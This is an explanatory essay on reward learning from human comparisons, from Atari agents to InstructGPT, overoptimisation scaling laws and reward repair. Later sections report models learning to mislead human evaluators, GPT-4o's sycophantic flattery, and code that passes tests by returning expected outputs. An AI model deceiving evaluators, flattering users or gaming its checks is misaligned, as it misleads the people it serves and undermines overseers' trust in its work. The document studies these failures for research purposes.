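This is a worst-case result. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri explains that a set of training data counts as unsafe if even one bad reward model could fit it, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Deep learning often does better than its worst case, and Fluri leaves open how many failures in practice have this cause. The two-room world shows that ordinary training can produce such errors, but not how often they occur in larger tasks.

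The clearest sign of this failure is a predicted reward that keeps rising while an independent measure of success falls. If no score exists, raters can supply the measure by comparing recent behaviour with older behaviour. McKinney and colleagues also recommend routinely testing the learned reward by training a new agent on it from scratch. They accept that someone who only wants a policy for the environment where it was trained can keep the policy and discard the reward model, but anyone who plans to reuse the reward needs the test.

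### What comparisons during training can repair

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation of the reward model only when they froze it. With online labelling, in which raters keep judging the current policy's behaviour, an exploit soon appears in the clips. Raters mark it down, and the reward model learns from their answers to stop rewarding it. Together with the Pong rallies, this makes a strong case for online labelling in games.

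The repair takes time, though. Ibarz's group sometimes saw performance drop for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the answers contained errors. In the runs with human raters, new answers arrived about every six hours, and in that time the agent took about 1.2 million steps, or some 22 hours of play. The team also picked clips at random, so an exploit had to become fairly common before raters were likely to see it. By the end of training, the team was collecting comparisons at about one eleventh of the initial rate. A temporary collapse is harmless in Atari, but it could do great damage if the agent were controlling a real machine.

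Online labelling also doesn't help when labellers have a bad view or a mistaken idea of the goal. The Pong and Breakout agents that dropped the ball for an easy hit had received new human comparisons throughout training, but the labellers kept treating hitting the ball as what mattered.

Even error-free judgements of the goal may not be enough to learn the right reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tested a version of the 2017 method in a grid world where a robot waters tomatoes by visiting them. A synthetic rater compared whole runs and generally favoured the one that watered more tomatoes. After 1,800 comparisons, the reward model rewarded every step onto a tomato square, though only the first visit to each should have counted. The robot stayed at a single tomato, much as the CoastRunners boat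 had circled its three targets. Later rounds of comparisons improved its behaviour, then made it worse again. This version collected comparisons in batches of 361 and trained a new policy after each batch, so it was less responsive than continuous labelling.

### Correcting a hand-written reward

Learning the whole reward from comparisons throws away whatever the designer already knew. Recent work keeps the hand-written reward and uses comparisons to learn what to add to it:

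repaired reward = hand-written reward + learned correction

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to robots in *Residual Reward Models*. For a robot arm, the starting reward might penalise the distance from the hand to the object and from the object to its target. Simulated robots needed fewer comparisons to learn with the corrected reward than with PEBBLE, which learns the reward from scratch. The policies also worked on a real robot arm.

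These starting rewards were crude but pointed the robot in roughly the right direction. Hatgis-Kessell's group instead looked at rewards that agents were known to game. In one task, self-driving cars earned reward for the average speed of traffic, so they blocked a motorway slip road to stop other cars from joining. In another, a program that set insulin doses kept treatment costs down but harmed the patient's health. In the tomato world, every tomato looked watered from the sprinkler square, so the hand-written reward gave the robot points for standing there.

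Cao's method did badly in the tomato world. The robot headed straight for the sprinkler, so the rater saw only runs like that. In the better runs, the robot watered a few tomatoes on the way, and the correction raised the reward for those tomatoes. The robot then had a stronger incentive to stay in that part of the grid, and it never explored the rest.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' alternative, preference-based reward repair, compares the agent's runs with those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few examples of human driving. Training penalises any correction to the hand-written reward for pairs of runs it already ranks correctly. When the hand-written reward ranks a pair wrongly, training penalises changes to the better run's reward, so the easiest solution is to lower the worse run's reward. This suits rewards like the CoastRunners score, which mostly go wrong by rewarding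 something they should not.

After two rounds of comparisons, the method beat every alternative on three of the four tasks. On the traffic task, it matched the version that learned a reward from scratch. The final policies did better than the reference policies they had started from, and the method still worked well with a random reference policy. But the results average only three runs, and a synthetic rater made all the comparisons. The method also used many comparisons, with 361 per round for the tomato and traffic tasks and 6,241 per round for the task of setting pandemic restrictions. On the insulin task, training longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse.

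Two papers give people an even more explicit role. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) propose that people first choose a short list of measurable outcomes, such as the duration and cost of a journey. Comparisons of hypothetical results then set the weight of each outcome. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) use a language model to write the list, then collect comparisons of imagined runs. A rater might choose between few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown and more cases under lighter rules. The resulting rewards ranked real runs more accurately than rewards written directly by a language model, though the comparisons came from a program or another language model, not from people.

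In both methods, people judge totals over a whole run, which avoids the mistake most of Booth's participants made when they ranked single situations. Both methods produce a weighted sum that a designer can read and check. However, the reward can include only the features someone has listed, so if nobody lists the political damage from a lockdown, no number of comparisons will add it.

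## Carrying the procedure over to language models

The agents of 2017 started from random behaviour. Raters would have no basis for preferring one random string of words to another, so developers start with a language model that can already write. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained to predict the next word in a large collection of web pages. The language model is the policy. It observes a prompt and the text it has written so far, and its action is to write the next token, a word or part of a word.

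### Whole answers in place of clips

Ziegler's raters picked the best of four complete answers, because a rater who has read a prompt once can judge several answers to it. The reward model was a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer that gave each whole answer a single score. It learned from the raters' choices using the Bradley–Terry rule, extended to four options.

A language model's answer gets one score regardless of its length, so the unknown constant in the learned reward, which could distort the length of a robot's episodes, does no harm. However, a single score doesn't show which words in the answer made it high or low.

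The procedure worked well for style. With 5,000 human choices, the model learned to continue passages from books cheerfully or with vivid physical detail. Raters preferred its text to the original model's 88 per cent of the time for the cheerful style and 86 per cent for the descriptive one. The procedure worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 choices, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, 71 per cent of the time for posts on the forum Reddit and 98 per cent for news articles. Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 96 per cent of the posts and 84 per cent of the articles, but they liked the first three sentences of the source even more.

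The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each source, they found 26 and 29 accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from a model trained on human-written summaries. Raters who mainly checked for copying could also work faster. The reward model had learned what the raters judged, which differed from what the researchers wanted, as had happened when contractors rewarded hitting the ball in Breakout. Ziegler and colleagues warned that testing a model on the same raters who trained it cannot reveal such a difference.

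### The penalty for drift

A policy that can write anything may find text that scores highly and makes no sense. Ziegler's group therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

total reward = r(x, y) − β ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, r is the reward model's score, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy gives the answer a probability of π(y|x), and the starting model gave it π₀(y|x). If training makes an answer 100 times as likely, the logarithm of the ratio π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) is ln 100, or about 4.6. With β at 0.1, the value used for news summaries, the answer loses 0.46 points on a scale where scores have a standard deviation of 1. The average of this logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy has drifted.

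The penalty keeps the policy's answers varied and close to the kind that the reward model was trained on. In the style tasks, where raters judged only mood or vividness, it also kept the text coherent. But it can't distinguish deserved scores from mistaken ones. The policy that maximises the total multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), then rescales. With β at 0.1, one extra point multiplies an answer's probability relative to the others by about 22,000, even if the point is an error.

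While reorganising the code, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug reversed the sign of the penalty too, so the model kept writing natural language. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings. The bug turned those into high rewards, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and discovered this only after training had finished. They suggested letting any rater halt a run, as workers on Toyota's assembly lines can. The reward model itself was probably sound, and if so, no test of its accuracy would have caught the error.

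### Labels in batches

For summaries, Ziegler's group used online labelling and retrained the reward model 19 times during each run. About 65 per cent of the time, raters preferred the resulting summaries to those of a policy trained only on comparisons of the original model's summaries. But a bug in any part broke the whole process, and the reward model might already have learned from a careless rater's labels before anyone noticed the problem. The team recommended instead collecting a batch of comparisons of the current policy's outputs, training a reward model on them, freezing it, training the policy, and then repeating the cycle.

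Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, sent raters large batches of paired summaries of Reddit posts. They trained the raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their work. Raters agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time. With this much care, the 64,832 comparisons took thousands of hours, whereas raters in 2017 had spent at most five hours on an experiment.

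The results were much better than in 2019. Raters preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43 per cent. Some of the gain came from writing longer summaries. Adjusting for length reduced the preference for the models trained on comparisons by about 5 percentage points, though raters still chose the largest model's summaries about 65 per cent of the time. The reward model was also biased towards length. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the new version higher 63 per cent of the time, while human judges preferred it 76 per cent of the time.

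Working in batches also meant that the reward model was again frozen during training, as it had been when new Atari agents exploited it. As Stiennon and colleagues weakened the drift penalty, the summaries first improved and then got worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences.

### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, moved from one task to whatever people asked of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model at the time. Most of their prompts came from customers. About 40 contractors did the human work, and the training had three stages:

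1. Contractors wrote good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned from the rankings.
3. The policy trained against the reward model on about 31,000 prompts, with no human labels and with the drift penalty.

A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so each prompt supplied between 6 and 36. Comparisons from the same prompt are closely related, and the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled the comparisons from all prompts together. Training on all of a prompt's comparisons at once solved the problem. The third stage also made the model worse at some standard tests, such as translation, so the team added a term to the objective that rewarded the model for predicting ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data.

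The resulting models were called InstructGPT. Raters preferred answers from the smallest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT's answers contained invented information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. Raters who had supplied no training data had much the same preferences.

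When labelling the training data, the raters put helpfulness first if it conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness. For the final evaluation, Ouyang and colleagues told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". By the researchers' own account, then, the training reward reflected slightly different priorities from the ones they wanted.

### Christiano's reasons and an objection

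In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explained why he had worked on RLHF. He thought the simplest plausible way to make AI do what people want was to have people rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train it to take highly rated actions. He still expected two problems: consequences are hard to evaluate, and a system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to correct, a possibility that is difficult to test for during training.

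Proposed remedies, such as having AI systems help the raters, also depend on learning from expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers Christiano spoke to thought this kind of learning was impractical, so they had little interest in how it might fail. A basic version that worked would let people study the failures and build the remedies.

In a comment on the post, Oliver objected that this work had made AI more dangerous by making it more profitable. He credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success and guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities research as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that someone else would probably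 have developed RLHF anyway.

The InstructGPT experiments bear on part of this dispute. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the first-stage model, which had only imitated demonstrations, 73 per cent of the time. This advantage is substantial, but a fair test would spend as much effort on demonstrations as on comparisons, and Stiennon's group said they could not afford one. A preference between answers also does not show how much RLHF contributed to a product's popularity, so the objection remains open.

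### Overoptimisation with simulated raters

Stiennon's group needed new human judgements for every point on their curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a synthetic rater. They treated its scores as the true reward and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then froze each one and optimised against it. The small model's score kept rising, while the true reward rose and then fell.

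Gao's group tried reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the true reward gained:

- reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d)
- best-of-n: d(a − b d)

The constant a describes how fast the true reward rises at first, and b how fast the reward model's errors reduce the gain. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, for example, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. The gain falls back to zero by d = 4.

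Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. The drift penalty did not change the true reward at any given distance from the starting model, so it did no more than stopping training early would have. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this finding might depend on their training settings.

Those reward models never received new comparisons. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether collecting new ones helps. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter model, standing in for a human rater, chose between them. The team then trained a new reward model and a policy to maximise its scores. The models they trained were small, with 410 million parameters in the policy and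 70 or 160 million in the reward models.

In the first round, the true reward collapsed when the policy drifted far from its starting point, but by the fourth round it no longer did. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained in every variant the team used. The best variant trained each reward model on the comparisons from every round and restarted the policy from the supervised model each time. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation.

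More data explains some of this, since one round supplied only 1,000 comparisons. But variants that used only the latest 1,000 comparisons also avoided the collapse, which suggests that it helps to judge the policy's current behaviour. This adds to the evidence for relabelling from the Atari experiments, though Wolf and colleagues used no human raters.

Gao's group had not found a clean formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. They assumed that the true values of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence allowed, they proved that the average gain cannot exceed roughly

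σ √(2 min(K, ln M))

The allowed drift should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller allowance wastes information, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Additional comparisons also bring sharply diminishing returns, because going from 600 to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only about 40 per cent.

In new experiments with a 70-billion-parameter synthetic rater, the best true reward followed this curve closely. The results ruled out growth in proportion to M or √M, but did not always distinguish √(ln M) from ln M, which fitted almost equally well for the smallest reward model. Aouad and colleagues selected from up to 8,192 answers from a fixed model and did not train a policy, so the rule for setting the drift allowance still needs to be tested in training.

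### When people approve of the wrong answer

In all these simulations, the rater's scores define the true reward, so a policy cannot deceive the rater, but it can deceive people. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models to answer questions and write programs, with an imperfect stand-in for correctness as the reward. The models learned to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators even when their answers or programs were wrong.

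To see whether the reward was the cause, Wen and colleagues retrained the models with a reward for actual correctness. A program, for example, earned the reward only if it passed all its tests. The models gave more correct answers, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, the new reward did not encourage good explanations, and evaluators who found the explanations unconvincing often said they were unsure. Approval can therefore overstate or understate correctness, much as Lang's group had shown mathematically for raters with a partial view.

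OpenAI ran into a related problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 25 April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, the model behind it. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company explained that adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had weakened the influence of its main reward signal.

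*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from deeplearning.ai, recounts that some testers had noticed that the model seemed slightly "off". But OpenAI had told testers to look at tone and style without mentioning flattery, and users liked the new version in trials, so the company released it. The trials measured much the same approval that training had increased, which is the danger Ziegler's group had described in 2019. OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The case shows that a model can please people with individual answers and still serve them badly, though it was not a pure test of the 2017 procedure, because clicks on single answers are not comparisons and OpenAI combined several rewards.

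### Programs as judges again

Developers now use rewards like the tests in Wen's second experiment alongside learned ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes training a reward model and then a policy as the standard way to align language models with human preferences. It lists reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards among recent extensions. In this method, a program checks the answer, for instance by running tests on code or comparing a mathematical result with the known solution.

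A program of this kind doesn't get tired or respond to flattery. But someone has to write it, so it has the same kind of gaps as other hand-written rewards. For example, tests cover only some inputs, and code that just returns the expected output for those inputs will pass them. The Lego robot that flipped its block exploited a similar gap.

Besides individual tricks, training might also teach a model a more general tendency to aim for whatever its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this tendency, which they call reward-seeking, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Their project involved OpenAI and included experiments in which completing a task conflicted with honesty. The problem could arise with either kind of reward, because a grader can be a program or a model trained on human choices. As long as the grader rewards what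 users want, good behaviour does not show whether the model is following the grader or the users.
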